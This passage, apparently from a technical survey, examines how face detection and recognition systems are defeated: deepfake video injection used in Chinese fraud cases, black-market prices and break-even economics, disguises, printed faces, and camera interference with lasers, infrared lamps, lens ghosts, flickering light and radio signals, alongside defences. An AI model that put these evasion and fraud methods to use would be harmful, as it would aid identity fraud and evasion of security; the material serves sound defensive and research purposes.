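The injected video attack starts in the moderate band because someone has to find a way to feed false video to the app. Access adds no points because the attacker owns the phone. Once that person sells a prepared phone with instructions, a buyer with no special skill can repeat the attack, and this repeat attack rates 4 points. A bank that rated only the first success would have the attack in the wrong band once the kit went on sale.

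The patches score 14 because devising them takes an expert and some visits to the shop, where the attacker never sees the detector's output. Printing another copy is trivial, but the score of 1 for that stage assumes that the patches still work, and a software update at the shop may force the attacker to repeat the first stage. Attack potential also leaves out the attacker's gain, the success rate and the chance that staff notice. An ordinary hat and medical mask would score 1 at both stages, so few shoplifters have a reason to pay an expert.

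### What attackers have done and paid

The best-documented criminal case is from Shanghai. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had operated since 2018. The group bought high-definition photographs on an online black market and used an app to turn them into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A specially prepared phone then sent the video to the tax authority's identity check in place of its camera's picture. After passing the check, the group's shell company issued false tax invoices worth 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million at the time).

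Later accounts have distorted the case. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, classes it as an "adversarial example", although the suspects computed no perturbation and the face in the video looked like the real person. Both this entry and Raff and colleagues treat $77 million as the money the pair obtained. In the original report, that figure is the face value of the invoices, so the fraudsters probably made much less.

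Two men in Hangzhou used the same method at a smaller scale. *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！* (马, 于 and 王, 2026), a November 2026 report for China National Radio, describes how they collected strangers' photos, phone numbers and identity details from a foreign social media app. They made face-swapped videos, played them through a virtual camera and logged in to the victims' shopping accounts. They then sold the delivery addresses and shopping-basket data, and charged other people for passing identity checks on their behalf. Legal Daily's *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026) gives the number of accounts as nearly 30. The court found that the men had infringed the public's rights over personal information, and ordered them to apologise publicly and pay 5,857 yuan in damages, or about 200 yuan per account.

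Other attackers have gone to prison for stealing modest sums. According to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), a man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform and stole 15,996 yuan. He was sentenced to four and a half years. In Changsha, a student bought a program that made face videos for a particular bank payment platform and took more than 50,000 yuan in four months. He also needed the victims' payment codes, which his accomplices obtained by posing as customer service staff and persuading people to install remote-control apps. The Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports that he was sentenced to one year and ten months and fined 3,000 yuan.

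Some groups make fake face videos in bulk. Police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 of them to register accounts and run scams (OECD, *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China*, 2026).

All these cases come from China, where courts and police publicise them, so they may not represent fraud elsewhere. They also include only people who were caught. Even so, the attackers used a narrow range of methods. They bought photos and software to attack the liveness check and the face match, and none of the reports mentions anyone trying to hide a face from a detector.

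The materials are cheap. *The Living Dead*, which Wang, Luo and Lau presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2023, showed black-market prices of $5 for an identity document with a good headshot, $300 for software with video lessons, and $250 for a prepared device. Photos alone cost about as much as the document. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a case in which a dealer bought pictures linked to identity numbers for about 15 to 20 yuan each, and three other defendants paid his group 50 to 100 yuan. Splaitor's *China's Facial Recognition System*, citing the newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph, gives a price of 30 to 250 yuan for a stolen identity.

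### Whether an attack pays

Grosse and colleagues assume that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost, and these prices make it possible to estimate when that happens. For someone who repeats an attack, the average profit per attempt is

*s* × *G* − *c* − *K* ÷ *n*,

where *s* is the success rate, *G* the gain from a success, *c* the cost of one attempt, *K* the cost of the kit and *n* the number of attempts over which the attacker spreads it. The attack breaks even when

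*s* = (*c* + *K* ÷ *n*) ÷ *G*.

At the Black Hat prices, *K* is $550 for software and a device, and *c* is $5 for each new identity. The Nanjing thief took an average of 695 yuan (roughly $100) per account. The table also shows a gain of $20 for an attacker who can only sell the account's data.

| Attempts with the same kit | Cost per attempt | Break-even success rate, gain $100 | Break-even success rate, gain $20 |
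|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $555 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 10 | $60 | 60% | Never pays |
| 100 | $10.50 | 10.5% | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | $5.55 | 5.6% | 27.8% |

If a liveness check stops nine out of ten injected videos, someone who makes 1,000 attempts at $100 a success would still earn about $4,450. Limiting failed attempts per account doesn't help much, because the attacker uses a different victim every time. Limits per device or payment destination may help, since they force the attacker to replace part of the kit.

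The sum leaves out the attacker's time and the punishment if caught. If each attempt takes work worth $10, the cost at 1,000 attempts rises to $15.55 and the break-even rate at a gain of $100 to about 16%. Some attackers also go ahead when the likely punishment makes the attack a bad bet. The Nanjing thief's 15,996 yuan would not have made up for four and a half years in prison at any realistic valuation. The estimate fits organised groups better than individuals who misjudge their chances.

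An attacker who could profit from one attack may still choose another that is more profitable. Suppose an expert charges $8,000 to devise patches for one shop's camera, and each undetected visit brings in $100 of stolen goods. The patches pay for themselves after 80 undetected visits, provided the shop doesn't change its software first. A $10 hat and mask that works only half the time pays for itself after one undetected visit, which takes two attempts on average.

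The defender can do little about the price of a stolen photo but often controls the attacker's gain from each success. A bank that delays large transfers from newly opened accounts, or a shopping site that hides delivery addresses after a login from a new device, can reduce that gain without improving any model. In the table, cutting the gain from $100 to $20 raises the break-even rate at 100 attempts from 10.5% to 52.5%.

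## Changing the face and the scene

Most people who want to hide from a camera, or to pass as someone else in front of it, know nothing about the model behind it. They can still cover their face, turn it, stand further away, change the light or show the camera a picture. These changes affect a detector differently:

| Change | Usual result in the detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hands or an object over the whole face | Missed face | Almost no facial features remain visible |
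| Medical mask or scarf over nose and mouth | Face still found | Eyes, forehead and head outline remain |
| Goggles or sunglasses | Face still found, though matching suffers | Mouth, jaw and outline remain |
| Hat brim, bowed or turned head | Missed face or badly placed box, mainly with high cameras | The camera sees the top or side of the head |
| Standing further away | Missed face | The face covers too few pixels |
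| Make-up | Face still found | Most make-up leaves the features in place or strengthens them |
| Glare, or sharp light and shadow | Missed face or poor crop | The contrasts that mark the features fade or move |
| Photo, screen, printed shirt or face-shaped mask | False face | The picture or mask has the features of a face |

### Hiding from the detector

*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reports how often three free detectors found a person's real face in various poses, using measurements from *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022). Eight people stood in a bright room, close enough for the camera to film them from the waist up.

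| Pose | dlib | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hands over the face | 0.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| Face mask | 92.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking left | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking down | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking up | 89.6% | 99% | 100% |

A mask alone is therefore a poor way to avoid detection at close range. It may work better with a hat and a lowered head, but the experiment did not include that combination.

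The perfect scores for RetinaFace also depend on the room. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) describes 10,000 hours of video from cameras on workers' caps, whose producers had to blur every bystander's face. They tested RetinaFace on 1,336 faces from this footage, many of them small, partly hidden or seen from above through a wide-angle lens. RetinaFace found 29.8% of the faces when set to allow one false face in every five frames. It found only 6.5% of those 24 to 32 pixels across, although such faces are well above the 10-pixel minimum published for YuNet. A detector that the producers trained on about 1,000 hours of their own footage found 87.7% of all the faces and 69.8% of the small ones. RetinaFace's low scores therefore come largely from the mismatch between the camera position and its training photographs, and an operator with an unusual camera position can improve them by retraining.

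Size also affects detection in ordinary photographs. Ömercikoğlu, Yönügül and Erdoğmuş (2025), in *The Impact of Image Resolution on Face Detection*, tested small detectors from the YOLO family on WIDER FACE, a public set of difficult, often crowded pictures. Version 11 found 58.7% of the faces in images 640 pixels wide, 38.9% at 320 pixels and 21.1% at 160. Shrinking the image also produced more false or badly placed boxes, and the share of correct boxes fell from 85.4% to 62.0%. Standing further from the camera has the same effect.

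Camera height adds a second limit. The camera looks down on a face at an angle of

arctan((camera height − face height) ÷ horizontal distance),

and a person who bows their head adds to that angle. Suppose a detector needs a face at least 10 pixels wide, seen from no more than 45 degrees above. For a face 1.6 m from the floor and a camera with a 90-degree horizontal view, the distances at which detection is possible are:

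| Camera height | Width of image given to the detector | Head level | Head bowed by 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 640 pixels | 0.9 to 5.0 m | 1.9 to 5.0 m |
| 4 m | 640 pixels | 2.4 to 4.5 m | Nowhere |
| 2.5 m | 1920 pixels | 0.9 to 15.3 m | 1.9 to 15.3 m |
| 4 m | 1920 pixels | 2.4 to 15.2 m | 5.1 to 15.2 m |

With the high camera and small image, someone who walks in looking at a phone is never in range. The RoboCap result suggests that the real distances are even shorter. An operator can check this before buying anything, and lowering the camera costs less than replacing the model.

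A detected face may still be useless for matching. *FaceMoE* (2026), which describes a recogniser built for low-quality images, lists faces below about 8 by 8 pixels, head angles beyond 60 degrees and heavy covering among the recogniser's consistent causes of failure. Masks are easier to handle. The recogniser in *MGFace* (2026) first decides whether a person is wearing one, and if so compares only the upper part of the face. The paper warns that this may work less well with sunglasses, which hide the part being compared.

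Researchers have too few pictures to test such coverings properly. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) notes that photographs of the same person with and without a mask are very rare, and that datasets showing scarves, masks and sunglasses at graded levels of coverage are rarer still. Its author had to assemble 858 images from several collections. Buyers who want to know how a current product handles a particular hat or scarf will probably have to test it themselves.

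### The Petrelli study

The broadest test of home-made disguises is by Petrelli and colleagues, who asked what people would do if they didn't want a camera to recognise them. In a two-hour workshop, six product designers produced 120 ideas without being told how the technology works. The researchers merged similar ideas, mocked up 50 and tried them on themselves in spring 2021, using two recognisers and more than one camera. Nineteen worked with every combination of recogniser and camera. They report that all 19 hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, and that masks and false chins failed because they left both visible. Most make-up also failed, though one design of geometric shapes worked.

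The researchers developed the successful ideas into seven disguises. Three were snoods, tubes of thin fabric that the wearer pulls up over the face, each with a different printed pattern. The others were safety goggles, glasses that shine light towards the camera, a straw hat with white lights under the brim, and a cap that casts moving colours on the face. The researchers had dropped stronger versions of the glasses, which used ultraviolet or infrared light, because those were bulky and needed wires.

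Fourteen white participants first wore the disguises in three places. At a simulated access gate, the camera faced them directly. In a corridor, it looked down from above a door, under a row of spotlights, and in a hall it hung high in a corner. Both recognisers identified every undisguised person at the gate, and accuracy stayed above 0.7 for seven of the disguised conditions. In the hall, only the better recogniser exceeded 0.7, and only for people wearing no disguise or the straw hat with its lights off. In the corridor, it also exceeded 0.7 for the snood printed with lines, which later became the most effective disguise at the gate. With 14 people, such reversals may be due to chance. The camera position and lighting made recognition much harder even for people without disguises.

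The main trial, in July 2023, used only the gate, where the system was most likely to succeed. The researchers grouped the 39 participants as white (22), brown (9) and black (8). Each participant walked up to the camera undisguised and in ten disguised conditions, which included each of the three lighted disguises switched on and switched off. The researchers then ran all 429 clips through 54 configurations of a free software package, combining three detectors, six recognisers and three ways of measuring the distance between templates. The system gave each clip the name that appeared most often across its frames, and accuracy is the share of clips with the right name.

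| Disguise | White participants | Brown participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Cap with coloured lights on | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Glasses with lights on | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Straw hat with white lights on | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Snood with crosses | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Goggles | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Snood with blobs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
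| Snood with lines | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With the most effective snood, accuracy for white participants fell from 1.0 to 0.18, or about four people in 22. Accuracy for black participants fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.75, a difference of one person in eight, although Petrelli and colleagues conclude that the white lights make black faces easier to recognise. The lights hid white participants better, but the table doesn't show that they made anyone easier to recognise.

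Each figure in the table comes from the configuration, out of 54, that scored highest for that disguise and group. A real site runs one configuration, so its accuracy against several disguises would probably be lower. Some configurations identified nobody in a snood.

The choice of configuration matters even more when judging whether the disguises caused missed faces or wrong matches. The study gives a count of detected faces beside each accuracy figure. For white participants, the count is 391 without a disguise and 6 with the blob snood, but the two rows use different detectors and recognisers, so the drop alone does not show that the detector missed nearly everyone. The count also seems to depend on more than detection, because with the same detector and the same undisguised clips it ranges from 222 to 414 as the recogniser and distance measure change. It probably leaves out some faces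 that the detector found but the recogniser could not match with anyone.

A later test allows a fairer comparison. In 2024 the researchers tried newer recognisers on the same videos, and the best result against the line snood for white participants rose from 0.18 to 0.76. They then kept one configuration, the recogniser QMagFace with the detector MTCNN, and added 3,000 strangers' faces to the gallery of 39. These are the results for white participants:

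| Disguise | Accuracy, gallery of 39 | Accuracy with 3,000 more faces | Faces counted, larger gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.95 | 373 |
| Snood with crosses | 0.95 | 0.68 | 325 |
| Snood with blobs | 0.71 | 0.30 | 338 |
| Goggles | 0.50 | 0.24 | 343 |
| Straw hat with white lights on | 0.32 | 0.24 | 408 |
| Snood with lines | 0.62 | 0.20 | 345 |

With the newer configuration, the line snood reduced the number of faces counted by 8% and recognition accuracy from 0.95 to 0.20, so it caused few missed faces but many recognition failures. Some of the variation in the counts may come from how long people took to walk up to the camera. The recovery to 0.76 in the earlier test also depended on a gallery so small that a few visible features could tell people apart.

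The wrong matches affect the people who are wrongly named. The system most often misidentified white participants as a bearded man from India, 55 times when nobody wore a disguise and about 950 times when they did. There were ten disguised clips for every undisguised one, so if both totals cover the same configurations, the rate rose by roughly 70%. If someone with a similar face were on a shop's watchlist, strangers in scarves could trigger alerts for that person.

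The study used free software because commercial services would have taken the participants' images out of the researchers' control, and a good streaming camera because the available security cameras supplied only compressed video. Each participant walked alone towards a camera they knew about. Newer or commercial systems may work better against the disguises, and crowded shops may help the wearer.

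### Printed and displayed faces

A false face is easy to produce when nobody is watching, so McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, looked for a picture that a detector would accept but a guard would not notice. They took a photograph of a face and nudged random pixels towards a plain background, keeping a change only if the detector still reported a face. One resulting picture no longer looked like a face to them, but it still fooled the detector 97% of the time when a webcam filmed it on a tablet screen. The detector was Viola-Jones, an older design that compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Current neural networks use other features, so there is little reason to expect the same pictures to fool them. McCoyd and Wagner also did not try to match the false face to anyone.

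Later work targeted the liveness check, since a plain photograph already gets past the detector. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) lit printed portraits with coloured lamps. A published liveness model accepted 7% of the prints in normal light and 96% under the most favourable coloured light. Under that light, 88% passed the whole process, including a quality check and the match. Two companies' liveness checks accepted only 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs taken under random colours. One required the area around the face to be in the picture, which exposed the edge of the paper, and the other often rejected the coloured light itself. The researchers could not tune the colours to the commercial products, so a patient attacker might have more success.

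Cao and colleagues also asked 40 people in the industry about attacks of this kind. Of these, 78% thought visible changes more harmful in practice than invisible ones, and half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. The respondents came from an online work platform and had read descriptions of the attacks, including the researchers' own, so the survey is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

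The clearest measurements of false faces since then come from T-shirts. Ibsen and colleagues used 1,608 pictures of people wearing 100 different shirts, each printed with a computer-generated face. Each of the three detectors tested found the printed face in at least 98% of pictures in every pose. Their average scores for real and printed faces were almost the same when the wearer faced the camera, so a system that keeps the highest-scoring face may pick either. Someone trying to pass as the person on the shirt therefore has to hide their own face. When they do, the printed face usually matches. Two recognisers accepted about 99% of the shirts when the attacker had the reference photograph.

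By comparison, Ibsen and colleagues cite an earlier test of custom silicone masks, which are far more expensive. Two commercial recognisers accepted at most 28.2% of the masks when set to accept one ordinary impostor in 1,000, and rejected them at a stricter setting. Although that test used different systems, a higher price clearly does not guarantee a better match.

Ordinary liveness checks did poorly on the shirts. The best of five methods had an error rate of about 12.5% at the setting where it wrongly accepted attacks as often as it wrongly rejected genuine people. These methods use only the cropped face. Ibsen and colleagues propose a check that uses the whole picture. A second model finds the person's body, and the program measures how far the top of the lowest detected face is below the top of the body. This distance is small for a real face and larger for one printed on the chest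 of a shirt.

This separated all the shirts from 152 genuine pictures. Zero errors in 152 independent pictures would still be compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 2%, and these pictures showed only 19 people. The method assumes one person in the picture, which is reasonable at a border gate but seldom true in a shop. It also fails if the attacker holds the printed face in front of their own, so it has to run alongside a normal liveness check.

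### Guards, staff and other cameras

In Petrelli and colleagues' gate trial, the most effective disguises were also among the most conspicuous. A patterned stocking over the whole face beat the recogniser, but a guard would stop anyone wearing one, and shop staff would probably follow them. With the ordinary-looking glasses, lights off, the recogniser's accuracy was still 0.73 for white participants. Goggles are a partial exception, because the researchers imagined them on someone dressed as a maintenance worker, whom few people would question.

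Patterned spectacle frames seem like another way to avoid drawing human attention. Harkness (2019), in *The Art of Defeating Facial Detection Systems*, remarks that people would take them for a fashion choice, but reports that in one informal trial a home-made pair did nothing against an unnamed neural face detector.

A face printed on a shirt is harder for guards to catch than one on a sheet of paper. Ibsen and colleagues point out that the wearer needs no free hand to hold the picture and can keep it under a jacket until just before the check, which makes the attack less risky at a supervised gate. Staff should look for people covering their own faces in front of the camera, which the wearer still has to do. A rule that visitors lower masks and keep their hands down removes most of the benefit of both hiding and printed faces, provided someone enforces it. At an unattended door, the software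 has to enforce it by refusing entry when it detects two faces or a face in the wrong place.

Human review that starts from an alert, as in the New Zealand trial, cannot catch a face the system misses. Biometric Update's *Grocery Outlet stores deploy SAFR facial recognition to ID suspected shoplifters* describes a similar arrangement in California shops. Their system also keeps video for 30 days, so staff can look back after a theft and add the person to the watchlist. If the thief wore a disguise, however, the video may provide only a poor reference picture.

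A second camera helps if it sees the face from a different angle. A hat brim that hides the eyes from a ceiling camera doesn't hide them from one at head height, though a snood defeats both. Two cameras side by side tend to miss the same faces. A single camera at face level, placed where people have to look up, such as beside a screen or a ticket barrier, may therefore help more than several on the ceiling.

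A body detector would produce too many notices in a shop, but it works better where people pass one at a time. At a gate, the operator can keep the barrier closed until the system finds one body with one face at the top of it. The check by Ibsen and colleagues returns no score when it finds no face or no person, so unless the designer treats that result as a refusal, an attacker could skip the check by hiding from either detector. In a 2020 experiment that Ibsen and colleagues cite, a computed pattern on a T-shirt hid the wearer from a body detector in 57% of cases.

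## Interfering with the lens and sensor

A face detector returns an empty list both when nobody is in view and when someone has ruined the picture. An attacker can therefore leave their face uncovered and interfere with the camera instead, using paint, light or radio energy. Researchers have tried only a few of these methods on face detectors. Most of the evidence comes from road signs, street scenes and barcodes, and it may not carry over to faces.

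### Blocked and blinded cameras

Someone who can reach a camera can cover its lens with a sticker, paint or a bag, and the system then misses every face, whatever model it uses. But the attacker has to walk up to a working camera and may appear in its last frames. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021), a study of lasers aimed at cameras, gives this as a reason to attack with light instead. It cites a 2019 press report that protesters in Hong Kong used lasers against face recognition cameras.

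A strong light saturates the part of the sensor where it lands. It also makes the camera reduce its exposure, which darkens everything else. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, measured this second effect with a projector and found that the rest of the scene keeps a share of its brightness equal to

existing light ÷ (existing light + added light),

with both measured at the camera. If the added light equals the existing light, a face elsewhere in the picture loses half its brightness. If the added light is nine times as strong, the face keeps a tenth. In bright surroundings, however, the glare often spoils only one area and leaves much of the image usable.

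A high-dynamic-range camera, which can merge pictures taken at different exposures, keeps more detail around a bright light. Kühr and colleagues demonstrated this defence against blinding on a test rig for vehicle cameras.

Blocking and blinding are easy to notice. Ordinary video software can raise an alarm when the picture becomes too dark or too bright, or changes all at once. The number of detected faces is another check. A shop with 3,000 visitors over a 12-hour day gets about four a minute. If they arrive independently, the chance of seeing nobody in a given five minutes is about one in a billion, so a gap that long almost certainly means a fault or an attack. In a quiet hour with 30 visitors, the chance is about 8%, so the operator has to adjust the alarm to the time of day. This check doesn't work at a side door at night, where the software would have to compare the picture with a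 stored view of the empty scene.

### Infrared light

Camera sensors register near-infrared light, which people can't see. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024), a paper on body detectors, explains that security cameras block this light with a filter by day and use it at night, often with infrared lamps around the lens. An attacker's infrared lamp is therefore most useful at night, or against a camera that has no filter.

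The first well-known device was a visor, tested in 2012, with infrared lamps that shone at the camera. *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light* (2020) reports that the face system in that experiment could not detect a face, but calls it doubtful that the result still holds, because cameras and detectors have improved so much.

In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) turned the lamps towards the wearer's own face, fixing three small infrared lamps and a battery to a cap. One person wore the cap in front of a camera for five seconds while turning his head as far as he could. The software, which used dlib to find and align faces, found no face in any frame. The test measured missed faces directly, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the model. But it covers one wearer, one clip and an older detector, and turning the head makes detection harder even without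 lamps.

Zhou and colleagues estimated that the cap lit the skin with about 2,100 watts per square metre, roughly 50% more than sunlight, so they limited each exposure to one minute and followed it with a five-minute break. They expected the cap to need stronger lamps outdoors.

They also used the lamps to make a recogniser mistake the wearer for someone else, which required a copy of the recogniser and several minutes of adjustment. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) concludes that most infrared methods are better suited to avoiding recognition than to impersonation.

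A door terminal that lights faces with ordinary white light can keep an infrared filter in place all the time, but a security camera that relies on infrared at night can't. Zhou and colleagues suggest using software to detect the light purple spots that infrared lamps leave on a face in a colour picture.

### Reflections inside the lens

When bright light enters a lens, a little of it bounces between the glass elements and lands elsewhere on the sensor. Photographers call the resulting pale shapes ghosts. Man and colleagues found that light from a projector can produce a ghost that contains a picture. The projector can be off to one side, in some cases outside the camera's view.

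The researchers used an office projector and replaced its lens with an $80 camera zoom lens. The targets were a camera made for vehicles and a classifier that distinguished eight road signs. In some tests they tried to make a sign appear where there was none, and in others they tried to change a real sign into a different one.

They considered two attackers. A camera-aware attacker owns a camera of the same type as the target and can measure where ghosts fall and how colours change, but knows nothing about the classifier. This attacker shrinks a picture of the desired sign to fit the ghost, which holds fewer blocks of colour as the distance grows:

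| Distance | Blocks in the ghost | New sign accepted | Real sign changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 10% | 0% |

A random guess among eight signs would be right 12.5% of the time, so this attacker achieved almost nothing beyond 3 m.

A system-aware attacker also knows the classifier's structure and internal values. This attacker computes the few blocks of colour that push the classifier most strongly towards the desired answer, rather than shrinking a picture, and allows for distortion by the projector and camera. At 1 m, this raised the success rate for a new sign from 41% to 100%. The gain was larger at greater distances, where a computed pattern can still work even though a shrunken picture is unrecognisable. Outdoors at dusk, with the projector about 4 m away, the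 system-aware attacker changed 51% of real signs, compared with 10% for the camera-aware attacker at that distance indoors. The attack failed completely at noon because sunlight overwhelmed the projector.

The attack succeeded less often when it was poorly matched to the camera, even with knowledge of the classifier. When Man and colleagues switched to a second camera without measuring it first, the success rate for a new sign fell to 75% at 1 m and 12.5% at 4 m. The second camera's simpler lens, which produced coarser ghosts, caused part of this drop.

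None of these tests involved faces. In a trial with a home security camera at 1 m, the computed patterns changed the label of every picture, but the pictures were of items such as sunglasses and a sweatshirt. A ghost 32 blocks wide could plausibly hold a face that a detector would accept, producing a false detection. Hiding a real face looks harder, because the ghost has to stay over its target and people move. An attacker who finds out that a product uses a free detector becomes system-aware at no cost.

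### Sensors that expose one row at a time

Most cameras use CMOS sensors, which usually expose the picture row by row. If the light flickers too fast for people to see, some rows receive more light than others, and the picture has stripes.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, tested flickering LED light against face detectors. They lit three volunteers with an 18-watt LED lamp connected to a switching circuit they had built, and photographed them with a phone from 18 cm. All three detectors found every face in normal light. In the flickering light, MTCNN and RetinaFace missed every face, and dlib missed between 93% and 98%, depending on the flicker speed. At 28 cm, dlib still missed 93%. The attacker didn't need the detector's internal values but did need control of the lamp, and could use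 the detector's outputs to choose the stripes that the flicker produced in the image.

The stripes depend as much on the phone's exposure time of 1/4000 second as on the lamp. An indoor camera often exposes each row for about 1/100 second. In that time, even the slowest lamp setting in the test would go on and off five times, so every row would collect nearly the same amount of light and the stripes would mostly disappear. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary camera in a dim corridor. An operator can reduce the risk by fixing a longer exposure, though moving people will then look more blurred.

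Fang and colleagues also tried to filter out the stripes afterwards. When the stripes were narrow, this restored most detections by dlib and MTCNN, but RetinaFace recovered only 27% to 67% of the faces. With the widest stripes, no detector recovered any. In a separate matching test, recognisers accepted two different people as the same person, but both photographs had stripes, so the attacker would also need to control the lamp during enrolment.

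Köhler and colleagues aimed a flickering laser at the lens, which also works where the attacker can't control the lighting. Their equipment cost less than $90 and produced stripes on all seven cameras with row-by-row exposure, including webcams, a dome security camera and a phone, but not on a camera that exposes all rows at once. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the lens and can find the useful details of the camera in its published specifications.

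To measure the effect, they recorded stripes from the security camera and laid them over about 7 million frames of driving and surveillance video. The strongest patterns hid up to 65% of objects from one object detector and up to 90% from another. The only face detection result is an example picture, so these percentages do not apply to faces.

The laser also works less well in dim light, because the camera needs a longer exposure and each flash then reaches more rows. A sensor that reads 1,080 rows 30 times a second starts a new row about every 31 millionths of a second. With an exposure of 1/4000 second, it is exposing about 8 rows at any moment, so a short flash marks a thin stripe. At 1/100 second, it is exposing about 324 rows, so the flash brightens almost a third of the picture. This amounts to ordinary glare and is much easier to notice.

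Thin stripes are hard to detect automatically. Köhler and colleagues built an alarm that compared each frame with the one before, and set it so that normal video never triggered it. In one comparison, the alarm caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the striped frames. They then added a few layers to the object detector and trained them to recognise stripes. These layers classified at least 98.8% of test frames correctly, but the training and test patterns came from the same camera, so another camera might need its own training. Dimmed or mains-powered lamps can also cause harmless stripes, so an operator should test any such alarm under the site's own lighting.

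### Radio interference

A sensor turns light into electrical charges, and its wiring can pick up radio signals like an aerial. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) tested this on CCD sensors, an older type that passes the charge from every pixel through one shared amplifier. From 3 cm away, a software-controlled radio with an output of about 0.1 watts could add a pattern to the image clear enough for Google's image-reading service to read the words in it. At more than 50 cm, the radio had no substantial effect.

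The attacker needs the camera's technical specifications and a spare unit on which to find a radio frequency that works, but doesn't need to see the camera. The signal can only brighten pixels, and the tests took place in a dark box, where added brightness shows up best. The practical demonstration used barcodes, and the study did not test faces. The signal had no effect on two CMOS cameras (a webcam and a security camera).

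CMOS cameras are still vulnerable if the radio signal reaches the cable between the sensor and the processor. The signal can corrupt pixel values or make whole rows disappear, which leaves coloured strips. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced such strips with a 3-watt signal from 5 cm, on small circuit-board cameras with exposed cables. They saw no effect at 20 cm. By their rule that doubling the distance takes four times the power, the same disturbance at 1 m would take about 1,200 watts with the same antenna. The true figure is probably higher, because signals close to an antenna weaken faster than the rule assumes, although a directional antenna would reduce it.

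Strips across a face could plausibly cause a missed face. Zhang and colleagues used street scenes, so they provide no figure for this.

### Detection with unexposed pixels

Zhang and colleagues' main contribution, published in September 2026, is a way to detect radio interference. Many sensors have a border of pixels under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to measure what black looks like. These pixels should give low, steady readings whatever the scene. A radio signal disturbs them along with the rest of the picture, so their program measures how much the readings vary and raises an alarm if the variation exceeds a threshold.

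The paper reports an area under the curve of up to 99.6%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, and guessing would give 50%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacked frames the program misses equals the share of normal frames it wrongly flags. The paper's summary gives this rate as low as 2.7%, from the same sensor as the 99.6%, but two other sensors had lower rates, 0.9% and 1.2%. A fourth had 4.2%.

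At an error rate of 2.7%, a camera that records 30 frames a second would produce about 2,900 false alarms an hour. If the program waits a sixth of a second for five flagged frames in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one every four weeks. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker has practically no chance of escaping notice for 30 frames, but a signal weak enough to escape notice in one frame will probably escape it in the next.

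Most camera makers don't let customers read the covered pixels, so Zhang and colleagues covered ordinary pixels to imitate them. A buyer would need the manufacturer to add the check or release the readings. The method also can't be expected to catch glare, infrared lamps, ghosts or flickering light, because the cover keeps light off those pixels.

### Who would choose interference

Most attackers have an easier way to get the same result:

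| Method | Distance or position | Tested on face detectors | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared lamps in a cap | On the wearer's head | Yes, one person | Hat and lowered head |
| Picture in a lens ghost | 1 to 4 m | No | Printed photo |
| Flickering room lamp | 18 to 28 cm | Yes, three people | Switching the lamp off |
| Flickering laser | Clear line to the lens | Example picture only | Sticker on the lens |
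| Radio signal, CMOS camera | Less than 20 cm | No | Sticker on the lens |

At the office door, a sticker or printed photo achieves as much as interfering with the camera, and in the selfie check the attacker can supply a video instead. At the shop, a scarf costs almost nothing, needs no power and would attract less attention than a laser aimed at the ceiling camera.

A person on the ground can use a laser to disrupt a camera that is out of reach, for example on a mast at a demonstration, and can do so for a whole crowd. An accomplice across the street could also interfere with a shop's entrance camera while a listed person walks in with an uncovered face. The accomplice would have to keep the beam on the lens, and the shop might still have a second camera inside.

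An attacker who wants to be able to deny the attack may prefer a lamp to paint on the lens, because paint is clearly deliberate while the stripes a lamp causes in the image look like a lighting fault. The person who benefits also carries no equipment. The method suits an insider who can alter the lighting. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), which tested it on image classifiers, describes an attacker who takes control of a smart bulb in a home to evade a doorbell or laptop camera. Such an attacker might not need to visit the home, although the stripes would still depend on the camera's exposure.

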